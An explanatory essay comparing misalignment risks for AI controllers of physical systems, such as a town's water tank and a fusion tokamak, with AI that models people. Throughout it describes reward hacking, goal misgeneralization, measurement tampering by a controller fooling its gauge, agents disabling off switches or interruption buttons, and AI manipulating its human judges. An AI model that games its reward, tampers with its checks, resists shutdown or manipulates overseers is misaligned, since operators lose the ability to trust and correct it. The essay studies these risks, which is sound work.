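# Are AI models of physical systems safer than AI models of people?

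## What it means for a model of a physical system to be misaligned

An AI model of a physical system is an AI system that has learned to predict or control matter, machines or infrastructure. Some only forecast, while others run equipment. For example, *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) provides practice environments in which learning systems release water from a dam, manage the battery of a small power grid and pick up parts with a robot arm. Chatbots are the usual contrast because they learn largely from human writing and human ratings of their answers. An AI system's human model is whatever it has learned about how people think, act, judge or approve.

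Some researchers have argued that an AI system without a human model would be easier to align, meaning easier to build so that it pursues what its designers intend. Whether a model of a physical system, such as a pump or turbine, could easily be misaligned is a separate question, and these researchers did not claim that it couldn't. Answering it requires defining some terms, partly because "model" and "easily" can each mean several things.

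### Predictors and controllers

To an engineer, a model is a representation of something, such as a set of equations for a river. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for the trained system itself, whatever it does. Robotics uses both senses. *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a learned representation of how an environment changes, which can be used for prediction, simulation and decision-making. A vision-language-action model, by contrast, turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) classes it as primarily a policy, which is a rule for picking an action in each situation.

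A predictor outputs forecasts and takes no action, while a controller chooses actions, such as valve settings or motor commands. *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes prediction as supplying the outcome of a given action, and control as choosing which action to carry out.

Adding a score and a search to a predictor creates a controller, as Yan and colleagues' navigation system shows. A planner proposes many sequences of moves and runs each through a world model. It scores each predicted outcome by its distance from the goal and uses the best sequences to propose better ones. The system then makes one move, observes the result and plans again. The goal is specified in the score, outside the predictor, so better predictions do not necessarily produce better control. Yan and colleagues found that more training lowered the world model's prediction error without reliably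 raising the share of journeys that reached their goal. When they kept the predictor and the search fixed but replaced the learned scoring with a more exact method, success could improve, though in one of their two main test environments the most heavily trained models still did worse.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues base the safety proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) on this distinction. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing any goal in the world.

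### A town's water tank

Water utilities spend a lot on electricity, mostly for pumping. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) addresses this cost using a model of the network in Randers, a medium-sized Danish town. Scheduling the pumps is difficult because demand forecasts have errors and the equations for the network are only approximate.

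A stripped-down version will do as a running example. One tank supplies a town. A pump fills it and an outlet valve lets water out to the streets. Every ten minutes a controller sets the valve's position and schedules the pump's speed, second by second, for the ten minutes ahead. The utility wants the depth to stay between 2 and 5 metres, the taps to run and the electricity bill to be small. The depth h changes from one step to the next by simple bookkeeping:

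h(t+1) = h(t) + [q(t) − d(t)] / A

Here q is the volume pumped in, d is the volume that flows out and A is the area of the tank's floor. The controller has a gauge, whose reading is g, but no direct access to h.

Reward is the number that training pushes a controller to make as large as possible, added up over time. Suppose the designers write it like this, with c for the cost of electricity in that step and λ for how heavily cost counts:

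reward(t) = 1 − λc(t) if g(t) is between 2 and 5, and −λc(t) otherwise

The gauge reading is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the depth of water in the tank, which is itself a proxy for what the designers ultimately want, a town with running taps. Training usually takes place in a simulator, hand-written software that imitates the physics, because an untrained controller could disrupt a real town's water supply. The controller tries actions in the simulator, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to more reward.

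The water task in *Gym4ReaL* is a fuller version of the same thing. The controller receives tank levels, pipe pressures, the time of day and an estimate of total demand, and decides which pumps to run. Its reward depends on the share of expected demand that the network supplied and on the risk of overflow. The physics comes from EPANET, an established simulator of water networks. In tests the learned controller did better than the network's default rules.

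Even a pump controller is "without a human model" only to a degree. Demand for water is human behaviour, so a controller that learns the daily pattern of demand has learned roughly when people in a town shower. That is a very simple human model, and it includes no information about what an operator would approve of or fail to notice.

### Error and misalignment

Suppose a controller that keeps a water tank filled underestimates demand during a hot week, and the tank runs low. The controller has made a mistake, but that doesn't make it misaligned. A misaligned controller competently pursues something other than what its designers intended, for example by finding a way to keep the gauge reading high while the tank empties.

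*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of how it plans to handle very capable AI, draws a similar line. Its example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. It defines misalignment as harm that the system causes "knowingly" against the developer's intent, and it uses "knowingly" broadly enough to cover even a pump controller. The reason for the harmful output, such as a flawed reward, only has to lie in the system or its training, where someone could in principle find it, rather than in a fact about the surroundings that never reached the system.

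A model can therefore be misaligned without having an inner life. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also doesn't require one for a system to have a goal. It attributes a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not anything inside it represents the goal.

Mistakes and misalignment need different remedies. Mistakes come from a lack of skill or information, so a better demand forecast should reduce them, but the same kind of improvement can make misalignment worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model would probably help the system make fewer mistakes in new conditions, but if the system is planning towards the wrong goal, it would also help the system reach that goal. In the tank example,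 a better model of the hydraulics would make the trick with the gauge more reliable.

One of the two standard sources of misalignment is specification gaming, often called reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the textbook example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block over instead of stacking it.

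Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right. The system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new conditions, where the system remains skilled. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order and could learn the order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that used a wrong order, the agent still followed it, steering skilfully around obstacles while incurring repeated penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralization, because in the second the agent also lost its ability to navigate.

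### How researchers drew the line in 2017

The earlier *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) divided the problems differently. It used small worlds on grids of at most ten squares by ten, each with two scoring rules. The agent received one, the reward function, while the other, a hidden performance function, measured what the researchers actually wanted. If the two rules were identical, a failure was a robustness problem, meaning that the agent had the right objective but could not achieve it safely or reliably. If they differed, it was a specification problem.

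| Specification problems | Robustness problems |
|---|---|
| Accepting interruption | Surviving self-modification |
| Avoiding side effects | Coping with changed conditions |
| Behaving the same without a supervisor | Coping with friendly and hostile parties |
| Not exploiting errors in the reward | Exploring safely |

The interruption world contains no human model, but an agent in it can still be misaligned. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses one point per step. Its shortest route crosses a square that, half the time, freezes it until the run ends at step 100, leaving it with a score of about −100. On a slightly longer route, it can press a button that disables the freezing. It scores higher on average by pressing the button, although the designers wanted it to leave the button alone. Researchers call aims like this instrumental goals. These goals, such as getting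 resources or staying switched on, are useful for almost any final goal. They do not have to be written into the reward, and Bengio and colleagues argue that they are likely to emerge in capable agents whatever goal the agents start with.

Leike and colleagues tested two then-recent learning algorithms. With some tuning, both became good at collecting the visible reward, but on the specification problems both scored poorly on the hidden rule. They had expected this, since nothing in either algorithm addressed the difference between the reward and the rule.

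The 2017 division now looks slightly off in one place. Its test would make goal misgeneralization a robustness problem, like an agent slipping and falling, because the reward is correct. Shah and colleagues, writing from the same company eight years later, list it alongside specification gaming as a source of misalignment. For the tank too, it is more useful to test whether the controller is competently pursuing the wrong goal, because a controller with a correct reward function can still drain a town's water.

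### Where the tank controller can go wrong

The reward depends on the gauge reading and the electricity bill, but not on whether water reaches the taps. Suppose the controller can close the outlet valve. Once the tank is at 4 metres, it could close the valve and switch off the pump. The depth would then never change, the cost would be zero and the reward would stay at its maximum of 1, but the town would have no water. The demand term in the *Gym4ReaL* reward would close this particular loophole, but there are others its designers may not have anticipated.

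Suppose the simulator's table of pump efficiency stops at 40 per cent speed, and the software extends the last trend below that. In the simulation, a pump that barely turns now lifts water using almost no energy, while a real pump at that speed lifts nothing. Training will find this error because exploiting it earns more reward. This is model exploitation, in which training prefers a policy because the simulator, or a learned world model, mispredicts its consequences. An ordinary inaccuracy, such as overstating the flow at every speed by 5 per cent, may do no worse than leave the tank a little low, but the gap in the table causes training to steer the controller towards the speeds where the simulator is least accurate. Krakovna and colleagues also treat cases like this as specification gaming, on the grounds that the choice of training environment is part of how designers specify a task.

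Suppose the gauge calculates the depth from the water pressure on the tank's floor, beside the inlet. When the pump runs hard, the incoming jet raises the reading. A controller could then run the pump for a few seconds before each reading, rest it in between, and collect its reward while the tank drains. This is measurement tampering: the system's own actions make its sensors report success that has not occurred. A jammed gauge would be an ordinary fault. If an outside party fed the controller false readings, that would be sensor spoofing, which can happen to a perfectly aligned controller. The controller can learn to tamper this way only if the effect occurs in training, so it could not learn it in a simulator where the gauge always shows the true depth.

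A controller that fills a town's water tank can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Suppose that in every week of training, electricity was cheap at night, when the town slept and the tank had room. "Keep the tank between the two levels at low cost" and "pump when electricity is cheap" then led to the same actions, so training rewarded both equally. On a windy, sunny public holiday, power costs almost nothing all day. The controller still follows the price skillfully, but the tank overflows and its reward falls.

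Shah and colleagues add a condition that helps somewhat to distinguish a wrong goal from a bad rule of thumb. To count as having a wrong goal, the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, which they judge by whether a little retuning would make it perform well. They call this definition provisional, and the distinction is hard to draw for something as simple as a pump controller.

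These failures are all familiar to people who train controllers. The chapter on common failures in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers reward hacking, simulator bugs, faulty observations and overfitting to one scenario, with examples mainly from communication networks and drones.

### Three questions inside "as easily"

Whether a model of a physical system becomes misaligned as easily as a model of people may depend on what "easily" means. It could refer to how readily the failure arises, how soon someone notices it, or how much harm it does.

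How readily misalignment arises depends on the size of the loophole and the strength of the search. The closed valve earns the maximum reward, so almost any competent training method should find it. The gauge trick is harder to find. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution, where a poorer one would miss it and end up closer to what the designer meant. This argument applies whether or not the task involves people.

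Detecting misalignment depends on having a second measurement. With the valve shut, the controller's log shows a perfect score, but customers start calling the utility within minutes. Bista considers failures like this, where the logged reward looks fine but the real objective fails, the most dangerous kind in the field. With the gauge trick, someone has to look into the tank, but a dipstick gives the true depth whatever the controller does to the gauge. Human approval is harder to check this way when the person judging is also the measuring instrument. Krakovna and colleagues describe an entirely physical task in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to the human judge to be holding it.

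Harm depends mostly on what the controller is connected to, and for how long. An hour without water is a nuisance on most days but a disaster during a fire. Harm also depends on competence. In the world of coloured spheres, skilfully following the wrong guide led to heavily negative scores, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misalignment, because testing and ordinary safety engineering already work well against failures that involve no adversary. For example, a cut-out switch that trips when the gauge reads low protects the town from a bad demand forecast, but not from a controller that keeps the gauge reading high enough that the switch never trips.

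## The argument for AI that knows nothing about people

A simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a camera because it was rewarded when a person judged that it had grasped an object, whether or not it had. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this gap between human judgment and actual results to argue for AI that does not model people. Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than narrow systems such as pump controllers.

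Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people actually want from the procedures people use to evaluate it, such as approving of whatever looks good. A human model captures those procedures. It might be a neural network that predicts very accurately whether a person would say yes or no to a description of some outcome. An AI system that searches for a yes from this network will find one, but the harder it searches, the weaker the yes becomes as evidence that the outcome is good. Kumar and Garrabrant ask for more practical work on systems without human models, but they do not conclude that researchers should abandon them, and they say their arguments are not meant to be decisive.

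### Checking the design of a transit system

In the main example, engineers ask an AGI to design the mass transit system for a new city. They are not sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from a made-up city, and then on stranger made-up cities to see how it copes with unfamiliar conditions. Each time it produces a sensible-looking design, with metrics and arguments to support it. The engineers must now decide whether to use it for the real city.

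Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the design more if the AGI had no human model. Such a system could do little to aim for the engineers' approval, so a design that looks good to them probably is good. An AGI with a human model may have learned what convinces engineers, and a convincing design can be easier to produce than a working one.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a system produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good, and every good design passes inspection. Without a human model, 5 per cent of the bad designs pass by luck. That is 45 bad designs, so a design that passes has a 69 per cent chance of being good. Now suppose a human model lets the system make 80 per cent of its bad designs convincing. Then 720 bad designs pass, and the chance falls to 12 per cent, even though the inspectors work just as carefully.

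Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student's score is good evidence of what they know if they studied the subject, but if they studied only past papers, it is mostly evidence of skill at passing exams, and increasingly so as the score rises.

Even without a human model, the inspection is not completely independent. When engineers reject a flawed design, they debug the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours versions whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when someone rejects a design and changes the system, whereas a system with a human model can tailor every output to its judges.

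They also raise the more awkward objection that useful tasks contain information about people. Nobody can specify a transit system without considering its riders, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them. How much this matters depends on what the task reveals. Knowing what an inspector tends to overlook, unlike knowing a town's daily demand for water, helps a system get a bad design past the inspector.

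The same reasoning applies when an instrument does the checking. A controller with no model of people can still learn how a tank's pressure gauge reacts to the incoming jet of water, which gives it a model of the instrument that checks it. The gauge readings are then poor evidence of the water's depth, just as a persuasive design is poor evidence of a good transit system. An audit is trustworthy when the system cannot anticipate or influence the check. Leaving out a model of people helps with that when a person does the checking, but not when a gauge does.

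### Manipulation and bugs

People need to check an AGI's behaviour as well as its designs. It might break into other computers, hide its activity or manipulate its operators, and Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a good model of human psychology makes all of this easier, because the AGI can predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will miss. They also think that, in the space of possible AI systems, those that model people are very close to those that manipulate them. A system that predicts how an operator will react to each possible message needs only a small change to start choosing messages for the reactions they will get.

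This closeness matters because software has bugs. Suppose a programmer accidentally reverses a plus or minus sign, so that a system minimises what it should maximise. A system meant to solve puzzles would become terrible at them, but one whose objective encoded what people value would work towards whatever they value least. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that the worst outcomes are more likely from systems with human models, because those outcomes depend on the information in the models. An accurate encoding of human values would also invite extortion, since an outsider could win concessions from the system by threatening something people care about.

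A reversed sign in the tank controller's reward would make it keep the water at the wrong depth and run up the electricity bill. That would be serious for the town, but the pump and valve limit how much damage the controller can do.

The arguments about audits and bugs concern how soon people notice misalignment and how much harm it does. They give little reason to think that a system without a model of people is less likely to become misaligned.

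By 2021 Garrabrant thought that he and Kumar had left out the strongest reason for avoiding human models. With perhaps twenty years of serious effort, he thought, overseers might learn to tell from a neural network's internal activity whether it is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a network that thinks about people is doing so for legitimate reasons or trying to manipulate them. If a task requires no human model, overseers can avoid this harder problem by treating any sign of a human model as a warning.

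Garrabrant acknowledged a gap in this plan. A system with no information about human beings might still reason about agents in general, meaning anything that has goals and makes plans, and that could be enough for it to act against whoever controls it. He found this less frightening than a system that models people, but still frightening, and he did not know whether a very powerful system could do without such reasoning. The alarm would also miss the tank controller's trick with the gauge, since that trick involves only physics.

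Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, agreed that manipulation is harder to spot when a system's task involves people, but he was much more optimistic that overseers could spot it. He thought that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, since physics requires little knowledge of them while sales and marketing require a lot.

Shah came to accept that the method of training matters too. If trainers reward a physics system only for correct answers, the rewards carry little information about the trainers. Some safety proposals also have people give feedback on the system's reasoning, so that it does not reach correct answers by dangerous means. The system then learns what people consider good reasoning. Shah guessed that this feedback would increase a physics system's information about people tenfold, a figure he admitted making up, but a sales system's by only about 1 per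 cent. Closely supervising how a system reasons therefore partly conflicts with keeping it ignorant of people.

### What a human model is good for

The tank controller that collects full reward by shutting the outlet valve has no model of people. If it understood why towns have water tanks, it could recognise that its designers had left the taps out of the reward. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that their proposal faces this difficulty, because explicit objectives usually omit things people care about, and nobody has a good way to turn a vague request into a correct objective without modelling people. The knowledge that helps a system fool its judges could therefore also help it understand what they meant.

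Shah makes the same point by counting bits of information. A system could behave in a huge number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. Twenty bits can pick one behaviour out of about a million. The most useful systems will be those that have the most bits and interpret them correctly, but such systems already understand people very well. Avoiding human models therefore means accepting less useful systems, and Shah doubts that developers would do so while their competitors did not.

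That objection is strongest for general-purpose assistants. A pump controller needs comparatively few bits, and engineers can write down many of them as a range of depths, a minimum pressure and a maximum flow. But they can still forget one, and a controller without a human model has no other source for the missing information.

People also provide examples of how to reason. Shah considered AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, proof that AI can do some advanced science without modeling people. But he bet that no one would train a system to reason well about science in general that way, because learning to reason from people is so much easier. Garrabrant granted that training without human examples also carries a safety risk, since a system that discovers how to reason through long trial and error may reason in an alien way that overseers struggle to follow. He thought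 this risk was different in kind from the risk of manipulation and was not confident about which was greater. In practice, developers have mostly taken the easier route, and the language models that now run some machines learned from human text.

### STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal activity, to make sure the model was not modelling anything else. Hubinger, who like Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought such a system could still be enormously valuable, for example by helping to cure major illnesses.

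He evaluates each proposal partly by asking whether people would like a model perfectly optimised for its training objective. For STEM AI, he thinks they probably wouldn't, because in the limit the best STEM AIs would likely have instrumental goals that put them at odds with humans. He hopes that real training would never reach that limit, and that the absence of a human model would make reaching it easier to prevent.

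Restricting the model's reasoning to its engineering problem would not be enough to prevent this, because the model might solve the problem by building a second model that reasons about the outside world. Hubinger suggests two remedies. Developers could use transparency tools to make sure that the model contains no internal process that searches for ways to achieve an objective. Or they could allow such a process but make sure that it is "myopic", meaning that it chooses each output by a fixed standard rather than by the output's later consequences. Hubinger thought either condition might be easier to enforce if the model does not have to represent people, because people are agents and a model that represents them is more likely to become an agent itself.

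STEM AI also has the strategic disadvantage that it could not help with alignment research. Its safety depends on never reasoning about people, including how to align other AI with them. Its discoveries might therefore make powerful AI easier to build without making it easier to align.

### Instrumental goals in a world without people

An AI system that knows nothing about people could still end up in conflict with them. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces the unwanted goals of current AI agents to two parts of their training. The agents first learn to imitate text by people pursuing their own goals, including self-preservation, and pick up those goals in the process. They then learn by trial and error to complete tasks, and almost any task is easier for a system that stays switched on, knows more and controls more of its surroundings.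 Training a system only on physics would remove the human text, but these advantages, which Bengio calls stepping stones, would remain.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of the claim about stepping stones. Its setting is a Markov decision process, with a list of states, a list of actions and a rule giving the probability of each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and nothing in the setting has to represent a person.

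A small version of the water tank illustrates the result. On its first day, the controller can either let an operator switch it off for good, or disable the switch and keep running. If it keeps running, it can hold the tank at a low, medium or high level indefinitely. It can therefore end up in four situations: off, low, medium or high. If all that counts is the average reward over an unlimited future, the optimal policy is to reach the situation with the highest reward and stay there.

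There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards to the four situations. The highest reward falls on "off" in 6 of them and on one of the water levels in the other 18. The optimal controller therefore disables its switch for three quarters of these reward functions, although none of them includes a term for survival.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging the best reward an agent could still obtain over many possible reward functions. If each situation's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the expected reward for a controller that is off is 1/2, because it has no choice left. For a controller that can still choose among three levels, it is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. Their theorem generalises this to any environment where the lasting outcomes available after one action include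 a copy of those available after another, plus some extra ones. There, for any reward function, most ways of shuffling its rewards among situations make it optimal to keep the larger set available.

The video game Pac-Man fits the description. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, while escaping leaves thousands of other outcomes possible. An optimal player therefore avoids the ghost under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

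The theorem concerns optimal policies, but trained controllers for complicated tasks are rarely optimal. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. The original proof also assumes a finite number of states and an agent that can observe its state completely. It relies on a symmetry that irregular randomness in an environment can break. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold more widely but had not proved it.

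Another limit is that "most" counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, whereas engineers try to write a good reward. The one they write for a particular tank might be among the 6 orders in which switching off is best. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that creates no harmful incentive to seek power.

They also say that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them "if physically possible". A controller that can only set a valve's position and a pump's speed may have an incentive to do this, but it usually has no physical means of doing it.

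*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how much anyone can predict from results like these. Some philosophers had questioned whether power is useful for most goals, and Tarsney considers the existing theorems too narrow to settle the matter because they assume particular kinds of goals and environments. His version allows any ranking of final outcomes. He finds some truth in the claim that agents tend to pursue power, but he also proves that it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. In those cases, we can't predict what the agent will do from the usefulness of power. The prediction works better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A pump controller has essentially no chance of that, so these results are of little use for predicting its behavior, but they are more relevant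 to a STEM AI of far greater than human ability.

Shah's view of STEM AI similarly changes with scale. He thought it would be the lower-risk approach for systems somewhat smarter than people, because a system would have to predict its operators to turn on them successfully, and a STEM AI would not have learned how. For systems vastly smarter than people, he was much more afraid of STEM AI than of the alternatives. A system with goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then act against them. A system that had learned from human oversight might at least have learned to try to do what people want. Garrabrant did not want anyone to rely on STEM AI forever either, and agreed that it partly postpones the problem.

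An AI system's ignorance of people reflects its training so far, and it lasts only while the system lacks either a reason or an opportunity to learn more. Most industrial controllers stop learning when training ends and receive only sensor readings, so their ignorance may last indefinitely. An AI scientist that can order experiments and read the results may have more opportunity to learn about people.

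### Keeping the knowledge and removing the goals

In the most developed recent defence of scientific AI, Bengio and colleagues instead proposed a "Scientist AI" that would know a great deal about people but have no goals. They argued in 2025 that an AI system can cause a dangerous loss of control only if it is intelligent, can act in the world and has goals, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. Their design removes the goals and limits the system's actions almost entirely to reporting probabilities. It would study human behaviour to explain it rather than imitate it, and they see no reason why a system would need to be an agent to model one.

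In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal argument for the safety of this design. LawZero, a nonprofit of which Bengio is co-president, expects Scientist AI to help researchers in fields such as medicine and climate change and to monitor other AI systems. LawZero describes its design principle as the idea that a system can understand the world to any depth without having a preference about how it unfolds. This principle implies that knowledge is harmless as long as the system has no such preference, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant worried about what a system knows.

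*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the full argument. Its predictor learns from text that a separate process has relabelled. An ordinary sentence claiming X becomes "someone claimed X". Plain statements of fact are reserved for things such as direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses whose truth the predictor must estimate. The predictor can then treat human goals and falsehoods as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to copy. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone acts on its answers, a property the paper calls consequence-invariance.

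They then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the paper groups all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, since the paper does not measure R or C in a real system.

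Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many false judgments of safety that fit together across many questions, and a predictor is very unlikely to make that pattern of errors by chance. They expect C to be small because nothing in consequence-invariant training rewards the pattern. Both expectations are plausible, but the strength of the guarantee depends on them. Bengio and colleagues have also specified what the relabelling process must achieve, but not a finished algorithm for it.

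The bound also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. The last exclusion matters a great deal for machinery. Suppose an engineer used a Scientist AI to forecast the level of a tank, then added a program that chose the valve setting with the best forecast. The result would be a controller with a goal, which the proof does not cover. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. They propose a guardrail in which another copy of the predictor estimates the probability that an action will cause harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

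The 2025 paper also considers narrow agents, such as systems that drive cars or operate robots for drug discovery. It concludes that people might operate them safely if their limited abilities make the risk of losing control small enough, and that restricting their actions to their own field would help further. But it notes that narrow systems might still collude with one another. Because this argument depends on how little the agents can do, it applies even to a self-driving car, which needs a fairly good model of how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

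### The claim these researchers did not make

None of these researchers claimed that physical tasks are free of specification gaming. Kumar and Garrabrant list research that would make AI without human models safer, including ways to prevent specification gaming, measure harmful side effects and contain a system securely. The research on specification gaming would be unnecessary if such a system could not exploit a badly written objective. Hubinger expects the best possible versions of STEM AI to conflict with people, so he does not rely on its subject matter, science and engineering, to make it safe.

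The stronger assumption is that physical systems leave little room for misaligned behaviour of any kind. On this view, a controller cannot flatter or deceive a machine, so if it scores well it must be doing its job. The robot arm that earned its reward by turning a block over instead of stacking it shows that this is not always true. Objectives for real machinery might still have fewer loopholes than human approval does, and engineers might find those loopholes sooner. The case against human models does not settle this, because it compares what systems know about their judges, not how well a reward, a simulator and a set of sensors represent what the designers want. Testing the assumption requires evidence from controllers that people have trained.

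## Whether machines are easier to give the right goal

Engineers can measure a water level in metres, but nobody can measure the helpfulness of an answer that way. This is the best reason to expect that giving a machine the right goal is easier than giving a chatbot one. The robot arm that turned a block over instead of stacking it shows, on a small scale, that a measurable goal can still be incomplete. Its designers could measure the height of the red block's bottom face. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a fuller objective would also have required the block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily forget such conditions, even though they are simple to write down.

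To state a physical goal exactly, someone therefore has to measure accurately and list everything that matters. A fusion experiment in Switzerland shows how people working with real hardware can do one without the other.

### A fusion controller and the wrong coils

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic coils hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. The coils have to keep the plasma off the walls, because contact would cool it and damage the machine, according to Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*. Engineers traditionally use several separate feedback loops, each controlling one quantity, such as the plasma's vertical position. They decide in advance which coils serve which loop, and they have to do a lot of redesign for a new plasma shape.

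Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, which runs the tokamak, replaced these loops with a single neural network (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). The network read 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. It learned by trial and error in thousands of parallel copies of a simulator, usually over one to three days, and then ran on the real machine without further training.

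The reward was based on measurable physical quantities. Depending on the experiment, these included the plasma's position, its shape and the electric current flowing through it. At every step, the software gave each quantity a score between 0 and 1 based on how close it was to its target, then combined the scores into one number. If the simulated plasma crossed an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil, the run ended with a large penalty. Degrave and colleagues wanted the reward to specify as little as possible, so that it would not restrict the methods training could produce.

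The controller did very well by these measures. In the main test, the plasma current was typically off its target by 0.62 kiloamperes and the outline by 0.75 centimetres. A reasonable aim was to keep these errors within 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. In another experiment, the controller held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's lead researchers, described a problem with the controller in a 2023 interview. His account is reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. The physicists had spent years refining their own controllers and were amazed that the network could hold the plasma at all. But it did so partly by using "coils that were not meant to keep the plasma stable". Riedmiller does not say which coils these were, but he says that using them this way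 put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known not to do it. The Lausanne team agreed that the network had found a new control strategy, but asked DeepMind not to use it again because they were afraid that something would eventually break. The researchers removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

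The controller kept the plasma stable, which was what its reward specified and what the physicists wanted. They also wanted an undamaged tokamak, but this was so obvious to them that nobody wrote it into the task. The controller was therefore misaligned, because it pursued stability even when this caused mechanical damage that its designers would never have accepted, and it needed no model of people to do this.

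But the repair was unusually easy, because the people watching the experiment knew the machine well enough to recognise the problem and could solve it by deleting a few options. The case suggests that goals for physical systems can be misaligned, but that engineers can correct them quickly once they see what is wrong.

Leaving things out of a reward can also be harmless. When Degrave and colleagues rewarded the network only for achieving a certain plasma position and current, it made the plasma less elongated without being told to, which eliminated an instability that makes stretched plasmas hard to hold. In both cases, training settled what the reward left unspecified in whatever way made the score easier to earn, and only someone who knew about tokamaks could tell that this solution was elegant and the other dangerous.

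Known hazards were easier to handle. The tokamak's power supplies sometimes stick at zero when the current in a coil changes direction. The researchers added a term to the reward that penalized currents near zero, and the network learned to raise the voltage as the current crossed zero.

### Choosing between measurable goals

Even a complete list of measurable goals does not settle how to trade them off. Tracey reports in his 2023 workshop slides, *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that the team had to revise the reward several times before the plasma was stable. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up study by Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), lists among the method's main drawbacks the difficulty of writing a reward that is learnable and produces accurate control.

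Part of that difficulty lies in how the separate scores become one number. If the scores are x₁, x₂ and so on, and all have equal weight, Tracey and colleagues' rule is:

reward = (x₁e^(αx₁) + x₂e^(αx₂) + …) / (e^(αx₁) + e^(αx₂) + …)

The number α determines how much the worst score counts. Suppose a controller scores 0.9 for position, 0.9 for current and 0.3 for shape. With α at 0, the rule gives the ordinary average, 0.7, and with α at −5 it gives about 0.35, close to the worst of the three. Setting α to −5 therefore makes shape the controller's most urgent problem, whereas the ordinary average lets good scores elsewhere make up for a badly shaped plasma.

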